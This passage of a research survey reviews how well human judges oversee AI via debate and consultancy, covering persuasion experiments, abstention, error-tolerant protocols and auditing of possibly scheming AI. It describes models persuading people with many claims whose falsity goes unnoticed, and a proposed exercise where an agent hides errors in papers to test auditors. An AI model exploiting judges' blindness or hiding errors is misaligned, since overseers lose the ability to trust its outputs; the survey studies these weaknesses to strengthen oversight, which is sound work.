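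Even correct judgments of the parts can lead to a wrong conclusion if people combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper, taken alone, halves the odds. Ten independent papers would lower the chance to about 0.1%. But if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, they might together be worth little more than one paper, and the chance would still be around 33%. Judges who assess each paper separately could get every paper right without noticing the shared assumption.

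Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes in AI-generated research to be harder to find than those in human research, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. They conclude that direct training on human feedback won't be enough for such tasks.

### More persuasive experts

The AI consultants in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment were poor at arguing for wrong answers, though later systems are much better persuaders. When GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, judges chose correctly 87% of the time. With half the proposals wrong, about 15% of the answers judges accepted from GPT-4 would have been wrong, compared with 31% for human consultants.

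*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 2025 and 2026 with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could earn bonuses. They moved opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

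Practice against the model did not significantly improve the debaters' results. But when the researchers limited the models to messages of roughly human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted ones. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

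The most worrying result for human judging is that people hardly noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. An automated system checked the claims, so some of its labels may have been wrong. Participants also weren't looking for errors, and nobody asked them to decide whether an answer was correct, so judges who expect deception might do better.

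The experiment resembles consultancy more than debate, because there was no opponent. It gives a reason to expect higher false acceptance from a skilled AI consultant than from the human consultants of 2023, but it doesn't measure the increase. In a debate, both sides could be equally skilled at persuasion, and the honest one could point out false claims. It is not known whether that would cancel the effect.

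Length limits may already provide some protection. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per debate speech, perhaps 130 words, whereas the unrestricted models averaged 294 words per message. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the models' effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. This fading does little to protect oversight, because the judge usually gives a verdict straight after the conversation.

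### Possible repairs

Judges could abstain when they are unsure. In Hubinger's proposal, an abstention would count as a rejection, which reduces performance but does not weaken the safety argument. The measured benefit is modest, however, because debate verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were still wrong 12% of the time, compared with 16% for all debate verdicts.

Michael and colleagues mention a stricter form of abstention, in which judges decide only if one side has proved its case, so an opponent's silence no longer counts as evidence. This should prevent some mistakes, but it gives up much of the advantage of debate, since protocols with few human judgments depend on treating undisputed steps as correct.

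Better procedures could also reduce errors. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after the first round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations. If that corrected all of these mistakes, the error rate would fall from 16% to about 11%.

Choosing better judges may be more promising, but the experiment provides only weak evidence for it. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. But 36 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of 8%, and the researchers identified these judges by their results, so luck probably helped. A fair test would require choosing the judges first and then measuring their accuracy on new debates. Bowkis and colleagues recommend selecting and training judges, and using structured discussion such as the Delphi method, in which experts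 revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers. They doubt that these measures will be enough for the hardest tasks.

Narrower criteria can make verdicts more consistent, but a rule that bans only obvious injuries will let some real injuries pass. A rule that allows only stories in which nobody could possibly be hurt will let fewer injuries pass, but it will also reject many harmless stories. In Hubinger's terms, an easily checked property is useful only if it still rules out catastrophe and leaves enough capable models to choose from.

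Panels of people with different beliefs can reduce errors that only some members share, although the experimental support for this is indirect. Giving each member a separate debate would also reduce errors that come from an incomplete debate, but it would require running more debates.

Of the repairs considered here, only error-tolerant protocols are designed for mistakes whose location nobody knows. They work best when the judge is already accurate. In Irving's protocol, Alice's argument must still hold after Bob overrules the judge on a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions. If there are 1,000 equally likely questions and Alice relies on a majority vote among answers that all favour her, she needs 21 answers when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. At 16%, the error rate of the debate judges, she needs 321, almost a third of all the questions. Few real arguments have that much support, so developers would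 first have to reduce human error by other means.

### Measurements still needed

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes many of the measurements that these calculations lack. It treats human supervision as a design problem. Since people make systematic errors, the aim is to find which arrangement of raters, assistants and discussion produces the best training signal.

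| Question in the agenda | What the answer would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Does weighting verdicts by confidence help? | The value of abstention and weighted votes |
| Does pooling raters or letting them discuss help? | How many errors judges share |
| Does extra time help enough to justify collecting fewer verdicts? | The best balance between accuracy and quantity |
| Which questions to a model reveal whether it is right? | How far judges can reduce false acceptance |
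| Do people rely too much or too little on AI assistants? | How often help adds errors of its own |
| Do small changes to the inputs alter the outcome? | Whether real debates are as stable as the theorems require |

Some of these questions already have partial answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, for example, discussion among people changed few verdicts and didn't improve accuracy. The agenda's question about time is whether people can learn to spend it where it is useful, not just whether extra time helps. Spending it well would mean deciding quickly on both very easy and very hard items.

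UK AISI also wants researchers to try theoretical protocols with people. One is the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which the agenda describes as untested. Another is cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. This stops the opponent from using an ambiguous phrase and later changing its meaning to suit the argument. Human experiments can only approximate cross-examination of this kind, because nobody can restore a person to an earlier state of mind.

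Other experiments study people who audit the actions of AI systems that might be scheming. Nearly everything these auditors see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive and hard to interpret alarms. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and an auditor catches 90% of dangerous actions while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones, there will be about 111 false alarms for every real one. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong can't show how people would perform under these conditions.

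The agenda assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in principle, even if the judge can't see it immediately. For research tasks without an agreed answer, Bowkis and colleagues propose using questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, or completed research whose results a model hasn't seen in training. They also suggest having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses AI agents to help find them. Unlike a random sample of ordinary mistakes, this would test how people handle errors chosen to escape their notice.
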